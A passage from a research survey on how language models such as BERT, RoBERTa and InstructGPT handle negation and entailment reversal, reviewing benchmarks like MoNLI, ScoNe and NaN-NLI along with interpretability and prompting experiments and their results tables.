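That calculation rules out the idea that swaps scramble the answers at random, which was never likely. Similar nouns have similar vectors, so if a swap between a pair about dogs and a pair about cars works, it will probably work with another pair about dogs too. Successful swaps therefore come in clusters, which makes large groups much more likely than if each swap succeeded independently.

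### What "partially" covers

Geiger and colleagues concluded that BERT "at least partially embeds a theory" of how negation interacts with entailment between words, because its internal steps match INFER's on four groups of MoNLI examples. Together, these groups hold 245 examples, or 9% of MoNLI, and the largest contains only 13 of the dataset's 69 narrower nouns. The evidence therefore covers only a few families of nouns, at one place in one model.

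They give four reasons why BERT could match INFER on more of the data than they found. They ran the full set of swaps at only one of the 36 places. BERT may store the relation in different places for different sentences. A whole vector may be too coarse a unit to swap, since it also carries other information. And they did not search exhaustively for groups. So INFER describes BERT on at least 9% of MoNLI, but the experiments give no upper limit, and BERT may handle the other 91% by a quite different procedure.

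*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a finer way to make the swaps. Its method, distributed alignment search, rotates a vector, which mixes its 768 numbers into 768 new ones, swaps only some of the new numbers, and rotates the result back. Training finds the rotation that makes the swaps change the answers as the algorithm predicts. BERT's weights stay frozen during the search.

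They applied it to a BERT model that was trained on MultiNLI and then MoNLI and labeled every MoNLI pair correctly. At the start marker in layer 9, they found 256 rotated dimensions for the relation between the nouns and another 256 for the presence of negation. Swapping values in these dimensions gave the predicted answer every time. Swapping the set of original numbers that best matched the rotated dimensions gave it only 51% of the time, about as often as guessing.

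A follow-up test complicated this apparently complete confirmation of INFER. Geiger and colleagues divided the dimensions for the relation into two parts and tested whether one held the identity of the premise noun and the other that of the hypothesis noun. Swapping one of these parts had the predicted effect 98% of the time. The dimensions stored the identities of the two nouns, rather than a fact such as "the first noun is narrower," as it had seemed. For comparison, the same test failed to split the stored relation into separate objects in a small network they had trained to judge whether two pairs of objects are both equal or both unequal.

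BERT therefore doesn't seem to compute the variable in INFER's first line as a separate step, at least not by layer 9. It may keep both nouns available and combine them with the "not" later. This would produce the same labels, but the possibility weakens the claim that BERT contains a theory of lexical entailment, because the model could be using information about particular nouns instead of the general relation that INFER uses.

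A perfect score from this method also warrants some caution because the search trains the rotation to succeed. As a check, Geiger and colleagues ran it on networks with random weights. The method found nothing in small networks, but in very large ones it began to produce the desired answers from random structure. Doan and colleagues later applied the method to Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini, using sentences that don't involve entailment reversal.

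### "If there is a 'not', flip the answer"

The second line of INFER checks whether the pair contains "not" but doesn't check what the "not" applies to. This makes no difference on MoNLI, because every "not" in the dataset applies to the changed noun. A model that reverses its answer whenever a pair contains "not" would label all 2,678 pairs correctly. The 2023 experiments have the same limitation, since their negation variable also records only whether a negation is present.

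Such a rule improves on both the cue model and ignoring negation. It depends on the relation between the nouns and uses the "not" to change how that relation affects the label, which is part of what a compositional reading requires. But it ignores scope. "The man who is not tall is dancing" entails "The man who is not tall is moving", but the rule detects a "not", reverses the relation and wrongly outputs "neutral".

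The rule also fails when two reversals cancel out, and here there is evidence that models follow something like it. MED contains 240 such pairs. One premise, "Every cook who is not a tall man ran", entails "Every cook who is not a man ran". "Every" and "not" each reverse entailment, so together they restore the ordinary direction, from "tall man" to "man". BERT trained on MultiNLI got 74.2% of these pairs right, which it could do by ignoring both words. After further training with HELP, its accuracy on all pairs with reversal rose from 22.8% to 70.3%, but its accuracy on the 240 double reversals fell to 28.7%.

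Yanaka and colleagues therefore improved the model on examples that resemble the training data but made it worse on a case that requires tracking how reversals combine. Training on MoNLI may have the same effect. She, Bowman and colleagues (2023) found in *ScoNe* that a model trained further on MoNLI scored 100% on pairs with one "not" over the changed noun but 8.9% on pairs with two.

### New words and new sentence structures

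MoNLI's split holds out nouns but not sentence structures. Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2020) found in *Do Neural Models Learn Systematicity of Monotonicity Inference in Natural Language?* that this difference matters. They generated sentences from a small grammar, using four quantifiers that reverse entailment ("no", "few", "at most three" and "less than three") and four that don't, such as "some". They also used seven ways of making a phrase more or less specific, such as replacing "animals" with "dogs" or adding an adjective.

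The models first trained on every quantifier with one kind of change and on one quantifier with every kind of change, and were then tested on combinations they had not seen. For example, a model might have learned from other sentences that "no" reverses entailment and that small dogs are dogs, and then had to decide whether "No dogs ran" entails "No small dogs ran". BERT got about 75% right, where chance is 50%. It got 100% after also training on every kind of change with two more quantifiers, one that reverses entailment and one that doesn't.

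This agrees with the MoNLI result. BERT can learn from a few examples that certain words reverse entailment and apply this to combinations it has not seen. But when Yanaka and colleagues added one adverb to the start of both sentences, as in "Slowly, several small dogs ran", every model's accuracy fell substantially, even though the adverb does not affect the label. Adding longer phrases reduced accuracy further.

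The models also had trouble with embedded clauses, such as "which chased some dogs" in "Some animals which chased some dogs ran". BERT trained on sentences with at most one embedded clause scored 100% on new sentences of those kinds, 75% on sentences with two embedded clauses, 55% with three and 50% with four. BERT trained only on sentences with two embedded clauses scored 100% on new sentences of that kind but about 50% on simple ones.

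A model that had learned how reversal works would find the simple sentences easier than the complex ones, since they have the same quantifiers and require fewer steps. These models instead seem to have learned which words reverse entailment in sentences of a certain shape. BERT's 90% score on MoNLI's new nouns could reflect the same kind of learning, because "not" plays the same role in the training and test pairs.

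## Negation with limited scope: ScoNe and NaN-NLI

A test of scope can expose a model that simply flips its answer at every "not", which MoNLI can't do. The test keeps the "not" but moves it to where it doesn't affect the inference. For example, "The boy who is singing is not smiling" and "The boy who is not singing is smiling" contain the same words. A rule that depends only on which words are present must treat the two sentences alike, although the boy is smiling only in the second.

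She et al. start from this kind of contrast in ScoNe (Scoped Negation). They took the 1,202 negated pairs in MoNLI and wrote five more versions of each, with zero, one or two negations.

### One cowboy, six conditions

Here, a negation is *active* if its scope includes the noun that differs between premise and hypothesis, and *idle* if it doesn't. The table shows one example, slightly shortened, in each of the six conditions. The premise and hypothesis are identical except that one has "horse" and the other has "racehorse".

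| Condition | Sentence | "Horse" in premise, "racehorse" in hypothesis | "Racehorse" in premise, "horse" in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| No negation | The cowboy fell off a horse. | neutral | entailment |
| One idle | The cowboy did not fear anything, until he fell off a horse. | neutral | entailment |
| Two idle | The cowboy, who was not old, was not proud that he fell off a horse. | neutral | entailment |
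| Two active | There is no way that the cowboy did not fall off a horse. | neutral | entailment |
| One active | The cowboy did not fall off a horse. | entailment | neutral |
| One active, one idle | The cowboy did not fall off a horse, but the competition was not important. | entailment | neutral |

A single active negation swaps the two labels. Two active negations cancel each other, so "There is no way that he did not fall" means that he fell.

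The label on the last pair in the "two idle" row is debatable. A cowboy could be proud of falling off a horse but not proud that it was a racehorse. In that case the "not" does affect the clause about the fall, and a strict reader might call the pair neutral.

### Which condition defeats which rule

The next table gives the percentage accuracy of several simple rules, assuming that each always identifies the broader noun correctly. ScoNe has only two labels, entailment and neutral, so "contradiction" counts as neutral.

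| Rule | No negation | One idle | Two idle | Two active | One active | One active, one idle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any negation means "does not follow" | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 58 |
| Ignore every negation | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 67 |
| Any "not" flips the answer | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Flip if each sentence has exactly one negation | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 67 |
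| Flip if any negation is active | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 83 |
| Flip if exactly one negation is active | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

MoNLI has only the "no negation" and "one active" conditions, where the last four rules all score 100%. The rule that any "not" flips the answer fails when the only negation is idle. The rule that counts the negations in each sentence fails only in conditions with exactly one idle negation. The rule that flips the answer for any active negation accounts for scope but not for two negations cancelling, so it fails only on the double negation.

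The average score is misleading because a model that ignores negation and one that counts negations without regard to scope both get 67%, although they fail on different examples.

### Models trained on other data, then on ScoNe

She and colleagues tested DeBERTa, a pretrained model in the BERT family, which other researchers had trained on MultiNLI and two more NLI datasets. They then trained copies of it on existing negation data and, finally, on ScoNe. They kept MoNLI's split by noun. Accuracy is in percent.

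| Extra training | No negation | One idle | Two idle | Two active | One active | One active, one idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0 | 86.0 | 81.5 | 91.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Negated pairs of Hossain and colleagues | 91.3 | 88.5 | 83.0 | 70.4 | 37.0 | 29.0 |
| MED | 84.8 | 83.5 | 82.0 | 58.9 | 99.5 | 97.0 |
| MoNLI | 96.2 | 87.5 | 99.5 | 8.9 | 100 | 100 |
| MoNLI and ScoNe | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

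Without extra training, DeBERTa behaves much like the rule that ignores every negation. RoBERTa matches that rule even more closely, scoring about 97% in the first four conditions and 3% and 5% in the last two. Tan and Blanco report only averages for their SNLI-trained models, 63% and 64%, just under the 67% that the rule would score.

Models trained on MoNLI could have learned to flip the answer whenever "not" appears, since nothing in MoNLI penalizes that rule. They would then have scored near zero on idle negations, which don't affect the entailment. Instead, DeBERTa scored 87.5% and 99.5% on idle negations and 8.9% on double negations, while RoBERTa scored 100%, 100% and 4.5%. Both sets of scores match a rule that flips the answer once if any negation is active, which suggests that the models already had some notion of what a "not" covers before they were trained on MoNLI.

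A less generous explanation predicts the same scores. Both models ignored nearly all negations to begin with, and MoNLI may only have taught them an exception for clauses like its own, which have a "not" just before the verb whose object changes. "The cowboy did not fall off a horse" is such a clause, and it also occurs inside the double negation, where the exception gives the wrong answer. The idle conditions have no such clause, so the models would still ignore the "not" there.

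After training on MED, DeBERTa scored 58.9% on double negation and RoBERTa scored 44.6%, while guessing would score 50%. MED includes some double reversals, which may be why these models didn't fail as completely as those trained on MoNLI.

### Asking InstructGPT

In January 2023 She and colleagues also tested two versions of InstructGPT, OpenAI's language model trained to follow instructions, without training it on NLI. They turned each pair into text in six ways:

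- **Yes, no or maybe:** the premise, then the hypothesis as a question with those three answers.
- **Conditional question:** "Is it true that if" the premise holds, then the hypothesis does?
- **Conditional truth:** the same "if" sentence as a statement, followed by "Is this true?"
- **Hypothesis question:** "Assume that" the premise holds. Is the hypothesis then "definitely true"?
- **Reasoning:** a request to explain the reasoning step by step and then answer yes or no.
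- **Structured:** the two sentences marked P and H, then an L for the model to complete with a label.

Each format was tested both alone and with solved examples before the question. Answers containing "yes" counted as entailment, and all others counted as neutral. The table gives the newer version's accuracy in percent.

| Prompt format | No negation | One idle | Two idle | Two active | One active | One active, one idle | Average |
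|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, no or maybe | 74 | 70 | 74 | 55 | 44 | 45 | 60 |
| Conditional question | 79 | 84 | 80 | 50 | 52 | 44 | 65 |
| Conditional truth | 98 | 86 | 80 | 43 | 66 | 47 | 70 |
| Hypothesis question | 69 | 90 | 70 | 51 | 62 | 42 | 64 |
| Reasoning | 90 | 88 | 94 | 72 | 52 | 46 | 73 |
| Yes, no or maybe, with examples | 86 | 66 | 80 | 83 | 36 | 28 | 63 |
| Conditional question, with examples | 92 | 85 | 90 | 62 | 34 | 34 | 66 |
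| Conditional truth, with examples | 94 | 90 | 94 | 64 | 36 | 37 | 69 |
| Hypothesis question, with examples | 98 | 96 | 94 | 83 | 51 | 40 | 77 |
| Reasoning, with examples | 99 | 97 | 98 | 89 | 69 | 43 | 82 |
| Structured, with or without examples | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The result for the structured format probably reflects the scoring method rather than the model's ability. The format's solved examples use the labels "entailment" and "neutral", so a model that copied them would never write "yes", and every answer would count as neutral, for a score of exactly 50%.

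The best average accuracy, 82%, comes mostly from conditions where a model can ignore the negation. When one negation affected the entailment and another did not, accuracy with the same prompt was 43%, even though the prompt's two solved examples came from that condition and included the correct reasoning.

She and colleagues conclude that InstructGPT errs much like a baseline that ignores negation. This fits the results from prompts with solved examples better than those from prompts without them. A model that ignored negation would get every double negation right and every single active negation wrong. With the conditional truth format and no examples, InstructGPT got 43% and 66% right, respectively, so negation clearly affected its answers, though not in the right way.

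Adding solved examples lowered accuracy in both conditions where negation reverses entailment, under all of the first four prompt formats, even though every example that She et al. print for those formats involves an active negation that reverses entailment. Perhaps the examples mainly taught the model to compare the two nouns. The older version of InstructGPT usually had a lower average, but with the reasoning prompt and examples it scored at least 54% in every condition, which the newer version never did.

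A high score on ScoNe's double negations is ambiguous, since ignoring both negations gives the same answer as cancelling them. *Meaning Beyond Truth Conditions* (2025) avoids this by testing pronouns. A speaker can say "It is red" after "Ann has a car", but not after "Ann doesn't have a car". A double negation makes "It is red" acceptable again. All the models preferred the pronoun after the plain sentence rather than the negated one, so they weren't ignoring negation. But three of them struggled to distinguish double negation from single negation, and two versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters preferred the pronoun after a single negation. Adding "in fact" to the continuation should have made no difference, but it helped most models with the double negation and made all of them prefer the negated sentence to the plain one.

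### The same model completes stories well

She and colleagues suspected that the NLI format was part of InstructGPT's problem, because a question about two disconnected sentences is unlike most text the model had learned from. So they wrote ScoNe-NLG, which has 74 groups of three unfinished stories. In one group, Glen is a fan of learning math in the first story, is not a fan in the second, and "isn't just a fan" but obsessive in the third. In all three, he then finds out that his new school requires a calculus course, and the model has to finish the sentence. A sensible ending depends on whether there is a negation and what it covers.

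The newer InstructGPT model wrote a sensible ending 92% of the time without solved examples and 95% with four. Its lowest score in any condition was 88%, for irrelevant negations without examples. The researchers judged the endings themselves. They agreed on 216 of the 222 stories without examples and 220 with examples, and excluded the rest.

ScoNe infers that the model can reason about negation but struggles to do so on NLI examples adapted into prompts. The model's results on the stories rule out two basic failures, at least in this setting. A model that ignored "not" would have Glen look forward to calculus when he dislikes math, and one that treated any negation as bad news would have him dread it when he's obsessed.

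But the stories are also easier than the pairs. In the stories that She et al. print, the expected conclusion always follows. Someone who isn't allergic to shellfish can eat shrimp, and someone who drives a BMW owns a car. The model never has to notice that a conclusion *doesn't* follow, as it does in half of the NLI pairs. For example, a man who owns no poodle may still own a dog. A model could finish the stories by linking related words and keeping track of the "not", without knowing which way entailment runs. The difference in scores may therefore come from the task as much as from the format.

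### Negating part of a clause

ScoNe mostly uses "not" next to a verb. *Not another Negation Benchmark* (Truong, Cohn and colleagues, 2022) looks at *sub-clausal* negation, which covers less than a clause. *Language models are not naysayers* (Truong, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Not the first time that they pulled that off". The "not" applies only to "the first time", so they did pull it off.

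NaN-NLI is a test set of 258 pairs built on 48 premises, most of which come from the negation chapter of a reference grammar of English. The researchers wrote about five hypotheses for each premise, changing as little of the premise as possible, for instance by moving the "not" or replacing "even" with "only". Unlike ScoNe, it has all three labels, with 117 contradictions, 97 entailments and 44 neutral pairs. Two annotators agreed well on the labels (Cohen's κ of 0.86).

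The base version of RoBERTa, trained on MultiNLI, had an F1 score of 0.86 on ordinary MultiNLI pairs with a negation, 0.68 on the MultiNLI pairs to which Hossain and colleagues had added "not", and 0.58 on NaN-NLI. Its F1 scores on NaN-NLI were 0.66 for contradictions, 0.65 for entailments and 0.21 for neutral pairs. The score for contradictions is only slightly above the 0.62 that a program would get for that label by always answering "contradiction".

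Further training on Hossain and colleagues' pairs raised the overall F1 to 0.63. The model then labeled every hypothesis correctly for 14 of the 48 premises, up from 12. Tan and Blanco later reported 13 of 48 for a larger RoBERTa with extra negation pretraining, so their pretraining helped at most slightly here.

The table gives the error rate of the further-trained RoBERTa for each kind of construction in the premise.

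| Construction | Example | Errors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| "Not" with a quantity | not all, not one, not two years ago | 55.9 |
| "Not" with a negative adjective or adverb | not unattractive | 42.3 |
| "No", "never", "rarely" and similar | They were friends in no time. | 33.3 |
| "Not" with a degree word | not very confident | 30.0 |
| "Not even" and "not only" | Not even Ed approved of the plan. | 26.1 |
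| "Not" in a clause without a verb | someone not afraid of taking risks | 7.7 |
| "Not" with a prepositional phrase | Not for the first time, she felt utterly betrayed. | 6.7 |
| "Not" in a contrast | They are leaving not on Friday but on Saturday. | 0 |
| "Not that ..." | ... not that you'll have any need of them. | 0 |

The categories are small, and an error rate of 6.7% could be a single mistake in 15 pairs, but the gap between the best and worst categories is too large to be noise. RoBERTa handled "Not for the first time" well, although it is a standard example of limited scope. It did worse on the 133 pairs that involve quantities, where its F1 score for contradictions was 0.48, compared with 0.69 on the whole set.

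For example, the premise "Not one, not two, but three of them made the mistake" entails that more than two did, and RoBERTa got this right. But it also answered "entailment" for "More than three of them made the mistake", which is false if exactly three did. This is as much an error of arithmetic as of negation. A few quantity labels are also disputable. In one pair, a company was in the top ten "not two years ago" in the premise and one year ago in the hypothesis. Truong and colleagues label this pair a contradiction, but RoBERTa's answer, "neutral", seems at least as reasonable.

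### The pull towards entailment

RoBERTa answered "entailment" more often when the hypothesis had no negation, and the difference was statistically significant. The labels don't justify this, because their proportions are almost the same among hypotheses without negation as in the whole set. The published shares imply that there are about 86 such hypotheses, of which roughly 40 are contradictions, 30 are entailments and 16 are neutral.

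All but a few of the premises contain a negation, so in most pairs only the premise is negated. McCoy and colleagues suspected that MultiNLI teaches models to predict contradiction for such pairs. RoBERTa tended away from contradiction, so that cue can't explain its answers here. Its answers fit better with the explanation that it ignores negation. For example, the premise "Not even Ed approved of the plan" and the hypothesis "Even Ed approved of the plan" are identical if "Not" is ignored.

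Truong and colleagues instead attribute the many false entailments to word overlap, which is a strong cue for entailment in MultiNLI and is very high in NaN-NLI. The two explanations are hard to separate with these pairs, because a hypothesis that omits the premise's "not" usually repeats the premise's other words. Both can apply at once, since a model that relies on overlap is little affected by a single word.

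### A notion of scope or a template

DeBERTa's perfect scores after training on ScoNe show that the task is learnable. It is less clear what the model learned, because ScoNe, like MoNLI, tests it on new nouns in sentence patterns it saw during training. Even among the solved examples in the prompts, "the man does not own a ... and does not own a cat" appears with seven breeds of dog. With 6,012 training pairs in six conditions, a model could learn where the negations that do not affect entailment tend to appear in these sentences.

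The repeated patterns also reduce the test's effective size. Each condition has 200 test pairs, but they use the same few broad nouns as MoNLI's test set, and many share a sentence frame. NaN-NLI is more varied but has only 258 pairs.

*Diversify Your Datasets* (Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues, 2019) addresses this weakness in the inoculation method of Liu and colleagues by using training and test sets that differ in one controlled respect, such as sentence complexity or the range of numbers. A BERT model trained on comparisons like "more than 7 years" failed notably on numbers from a different range, which a test on the same range might have missed. The same approach could be applied to ScoNe by training a model on some constructions in which a negation has no effect on the entailment, such as a relative clause ("who was not old"), and testing it on others, such as an "until" clause. Success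 would be much better evidence that the model has a general notion of scope. It isn't guaranteed, though, as the experiments of Yanaka and colleagues suggest, since adding one adverb lowered the accuracy of every model they tested.

Having only two labels also limits ScoNe. As on MoNLI, the cue model scores 50% on pairs with a negation, the same as guessing. Only results for each label would distinguish it from guessing.

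Results on natural text give some idea of how far the problem extends beyond templates. Some of the rewritten passages in the CondaQA question-answering test change the scope of a negation. Tan and Blanco found that RoBERTa-large answered both the original and the rewritten version correctly for 27% of questions when the rewrite changed the scope, and for 51% when it was only a paraphrase. Their best pretraining raised these figures to 46% and 66%. Some of the gap is expected, because a paraphrase doesn't change the answer, so a model can get both versions right without processing the negation.

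Another approach is to ask models directly for the scope of a negation. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, gave two language models ten solved examples from product and other reviews, then asked them to mark what a "not", "no" or "n't" covers. Qwen3-4B got 76% right when asked to copy out the words in the scope, 70% when asked to put brackets around them, and 33% when asked to name only the last word. A simple heuristic scored 56% or 57% on all three. Both models failed completely on a fourth format, a string of zeros and ones marking each word.

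The scope is the same in all four formats, so the drop from 76% to 0% must come from how the models had to report it. InstructGPT's results on pairs and stories vary similarly with the format. A low score on one format is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a notion of scope, though a model that understood scope well should have little trouble naming the last word.

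## Large language models asked about entailment under negation

A large language model can label an NLI pair without fine-tuning on SNLI or MultiNLI. The researcher writes a prompt containing the premise, the hypothesis and a question such as "True, False, or Neither?", and takes the model's reply as the label. Skipping fine-tuning removes the most direct way for a model to learn that "nobody" goes with contradiction, but the model may still have learned this from public NLI datasets in its pretraining text or instruction-tuning examples.

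Prompting also adds new sources of error. A model may be biased toward answering "True" rather than "False" whatever the question, misinterpret an ambiguous question, or answer from a memorized fact instead of the premise. A wrong answer to a negated question may therefore have little to do with negation.

### Completing a negated sentence

In the first tests of this kind, models had to finish a sentence. Ettinger (2020), in *What BERT Is Not*, found that BERT still favored "bird" after "A robin is not a", as if the "not" were missing. Kassner and Schütze (2020), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, found the same insensitivity to negation, and found that models tend to repeat a word that has just appeared in the prompt.

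In *Language models are not naysayers* (June 2023), Truong and colleagues ran a similar test on GPT-Neo, a family of open models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, and on OpenAI's GPT-3 and InstructGPT. For a prompt such as "Ibuprofen isn't a kind of", they had a list *W* of wrong completions, including "painkiller" and "drug". If *w*<sub>i</sub> is a model's *i*-th most probable next word and *c*<sub>i</sub> is its probability, the weighted hit rate is

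WHR<sub>k</sub> = Σ<sub>i≤k</sub> *c*<sub>i</sub> · 1(*w*<sub>i</sub> ∈ *W*) / Σ<sub>i≤k</sub> *c*<sub>i</sub>

where 1(·) is 1 if the word is on the list and 0 otherwise. If the top two predictions are "drug" at 0.3 and "problem" at 0.1, the rate is 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. Lower is better.

The smallest GPT-Neo did best, and the error rate rose with model size. It was 0.083 for the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, 0.172 for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and 0.195 for InstructGPT. Truong and colleagues concluded that larger models are less sensitive to negation. But a model that hasn't learned that ibuprofen is a painkiller can't make the mistake this test counts, so part of the trend may come from larger models having learned more facts.

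Putting the true statement first ("Ibuprofen is a kind of medicine. Ibuprofen isn't a kind of") made the models do worse, although it should have made the task easier. The hit rate rose sharply because the models repeated the word they had just read.

### Entailment prompts in 2023

Truong and colleagues also prompted the models with Hossain and colleagues' negated benchmark pairs, NaN-NLI, and MoNLI's 200 negated test pairs. One version of the prompt included the sentence "The question requires reasoning about negation." The table gives accuracy in percent. The first column of scores is calculated from the published label shares.

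| Test pairs | Always the most common label | GPT-J | GPT-3 | InstructGPT | InstructGPT with the added sentence | Flan-T5-XXL with the added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE with "not" added | 78.9 | 21.1 | 52.5 | 76.7 | 80.7 | 77.0 |
| SNLI with "not" added | 56.5 | 31.6 | 26.7 | 64.0 | 67.3 | 47.7 |
| MultiNLI with "not" added | 39.3 | 27.5 | 35.9 | 54.8 | 62.5 | 35.4 |
| NaN-NLI | 45.3 | 29.8 | 46.9 | 64.7 | 68.2 | 37.6 |
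| MoNLI, negated | 50.0 | 50.0 | 54.0 | 47.0 | 40.0 | 50.0 |

GPT-J scored 21.1% on the RTE pairs, which is exactly the share of entailments among them, so it almost certainly answered "entailment" every time. Its 50.0% on MoNLI is consistent with doing the same there. Across the GPT-Neo family, model size made almost no difference to entailment scores, and most scores were below chance.

Training a model to follow instructions helped much more than size did. InstructGPT beat GPT-3 on every set except MoNLI, and Flan-T5, an instruction-trained model about 16 times smaller than GPT-3, beat it on two of the five sets. On the SNLI pairs, InstructGPT also scored higher than a RoBERTa model trained on SNLI, which got 51.9%. Truong and colleagues warn that OpenAI had not disclosed its instruction data, which may have contained similar tasks.

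MoNLI is the exception, and the extra sentence made the results worse. With it, InstructGPT got 80 of the 200 pairs right, while guessing would get about 100, give or take 7. Truong and colleagues think the model had learned that dogs are animals but applied this in the same direction with or without the "not". This is a milder form of the ignored negation behind BERT's 2.2%. The prompt format also matters, since InstructGPT's accuracy on the same kind of pair ranged from 44% to 66% when She and colleagues changed only the format.

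Truong and colleagues reported accuracy but not errors by label, so the other rows don't show which failure was more common. They also noted that ChatGPT, which was new at the time, did well on some of the hardest examples, and that their findings might not hold for later models.

### "Never part of birds"

A larger study, *This is not a Dataset* (García-Ferrero, Altuna and colleagues, October 2023), does make it possible to tell the failures apart. The researchers generated 381,300 sentences from WordNet, about two-thirds of them with a negation, and asked models whether each was true or false. They gave no premise, so the model had to know the fact. For each fact, such as that birds have bills, they wrote affirmative and negated sentences, then replaced one of the words with an unrelated one to make the fact false.

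Each simple strategy gives a different pattern across the four kinds of sentence. The first three rows of the table show these patterns, and the remaining rows show measured accuracy in percent.

| | "Bills are commonly part of birds" (true) | "Bills are never part of birds" (false) | "Bills are commonly part of human bodies" (false) | "Bills are never part of human bodies" (true) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
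| Always answer "True" | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Know the facts, ignore negation | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Know the facts, answer "False" to any negation | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| LLaMA 65B | 96.3 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 99.3 |
| T5-XXL | 96.6 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 99.8 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 86.1 | 96.1 | 94.6 | 6.2 |
| Vicuna 13B | 83.1 | 85.1 | 78.0 | 2.6 |

The match isn't exact, partly because about 5% of the sentences concern antonyms and follow a different pattern.

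LLaMA and T5, which had no instruction training, answered "True" to nearly everything, including the claim that bills are part of human bodies, so their answers are weak evidence about how they handle negation. Flan-T5, which is T5 with instruction training, answered "False" whenever it found a negation, although it had not been trained on these sentences. This is the closest that any prompted model in these studies comes to the cue error of the models trained on SNLI.

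A rule like that also gets roughly 67% right if two-thirds of the sentences contain a negation and about half of those are false. Flan-T5, the best model in the main comparison, scored 66.1%.

A model might reject "Bills are never part of human bodies" simply because the sentence is odd. The antonym sentences help address this concern because they can be true and negated without an unrelated word, as in the statement that expenditure and income are the same thing "in no context". Flan-T5 got only 22% to 26% of such sentences right, compared with 98% of the negated sentences that were false. Still, many of the sentences are strange. Two native speakers agreed with about 90% of the labels in a sample of 220, but one judged only 20% of the sentences to be ones a person might say, and the other 46%.

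García-Ferrero and colleagues then trained Flan-T5 and Vicuna on about 268,000 of the sentences and tested them on different facts. Vicuna reached 95.7% and Flan-T5 94.1%, above the human judges. What Vicuna had learned depended closely on what it had trained on:

- With only affirmative sentences, it got 96% of new affirmative sentences right but about 6% of negated ones, so it ignored the negation.
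- With only negated sentences, it got 96% of those right and 4.5% of affirmative ones.
- With affirmative sentences and negations of a whole clause, it scored 96% on clause negation but 35% on negation of part of a clause ("in no context").
- With affirmative sentences and negations of part of a clause, it scored at least 95% on both kinds.

The difference between the last two results is hard to explain if Vicuna learned one general operation. Training on one sentence pattern also did not carry over to every other pattern, and the networks trained on a single tautology had the same limitation.

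### Prompted models in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 the strongest models mostly coped with negation in simple inferences. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested reasoning with rules that allow exceptions, and seven of its inference patterns involve negation. Models that scored above 90% overall generally handled these patterns well, but GPT-4o fell to chance or below on three of them when the prompt included no solved examples, and Claude 3 Opus did worse on one. Weaker models varied so much that the study attributes the failures to quirks of particular models rather than a general problem with negation. Grouping models by overall score slightly favors that conclusion, because a model that struggles with the seven negation patterns is less likely to score above 90% overall.

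Small models still scored near chance on entailment reversal in 2026. In September, Tan and Blanco prompted two Llama 3.2 models with the negated MoNLI pairs, where guessing gives 50%. The 1-billion-parameter model got 43.5% right and the 3-billion-parameter model got 48.5%. On ScoNe they scored 49.2% and 53.4%. BERT, by contrast, had learned from SNLI to compare the nouns, so it was wrong almost every time. Scores near 50% fit guessing or the cue model better than ignored negation.

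The three-label results of Doan and colleagues (November 2026) are more informative. Their events involve invented places and objects such as "PlaceA", so the model cannot answer from memorized facts. In the simplest version, the model receives one statement and one claim, and "did not" appears in either, both or neither. If the two describe the same event, the claim is true when both or neither are negated, and false otherwise. If they describe different events, the answer is "cannot be determined".

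| Model | Same event (%) | Different events (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100.0 | 98.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.7 | 94.8 |
| Phi-4 Mini | 93.3 | 98.9 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 95.9 | 51.7 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 90.1 | 57.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.9 | 0.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50.1 | 0.1 |

On the same-event pairs, a model that ignored every "not" would always answer "true" and score 50%. A model that treated any "not" as a sign of contradiction would be wrong only when both sentences are negated, and would score 75%. The top five models scored higher than both. Granite and OLMo handled "not" well but answered "true" or "false" on about half the pairs with different events, so they often failed to recognize that the premise leaves the claim open.

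Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 scored about 50% because they answered "true" to almost every question. Llama's errors may come partly from how it chooses an answer. Doan and colleagues compared the scores each model gave to "true" and "false" before and after they negated the relevant statement. Llama's relative scores shifted in the right direction 75.5% of the time, although its final answer seldom changed. Gemma 2's shifted in the right direction only 40.6% of the time, which gives no evidence that it handles negation better than its answers suggest.

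Natural sentences were harder. Doan and colleagues used 155 MultiNLI pairs for which Hossain and colleagues had written all four combinations of negation, selecting only pairs where one "not" gives a contradiction and two give an entailment. Qwen3-8B got 80.2% of the resulting 620 pairs right and Phi-4 Mini 54.8%. A cue model would score 75% on this selection, only about 5 points below Qwen3-8B, but it would never get all four versions of a pair right. Qwen3-8B did so for 54.8% of the original pairs and Phi-4 Mini for 18.1%. If Qwen3-8B's errors were spread at random, it would get all four versions right for only about 41% (0.802 to the fourth power). Its errors therefore cluster in particular pairs, which suggests that the content of those pairs caused many of them.

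Doan and colleagues do not break these scores down by label, and they tested no model larger than 12 billion parameters. Their pairs also can't be used to detect the counting rule, because when the events match, one negation always means "false" and two always mean "true". A model could get every pair right and still fail on "not moving" and "not dancing".

### "Incorrect" and "not correct"

In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (July 2026), Hasan, Greff and Grissom included stronger models and found what looked like a severe problem with negation. They gave 29 models short premises with "probably", "might" or "must" and asked yes-or-no questions about what follows. For example, if a guest must be at the party, the guest will probably be there, but if the guest only might be there, it doesn't follow that this is probable. They asked each question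 in a plain form ("Is it true that ...?") and a negated form ("Is it false that ...?"). They turned off step-by-step reasoning where the settings allowed and scored only the first word of each answer.

The table shows accuracy in percent for some of the models.

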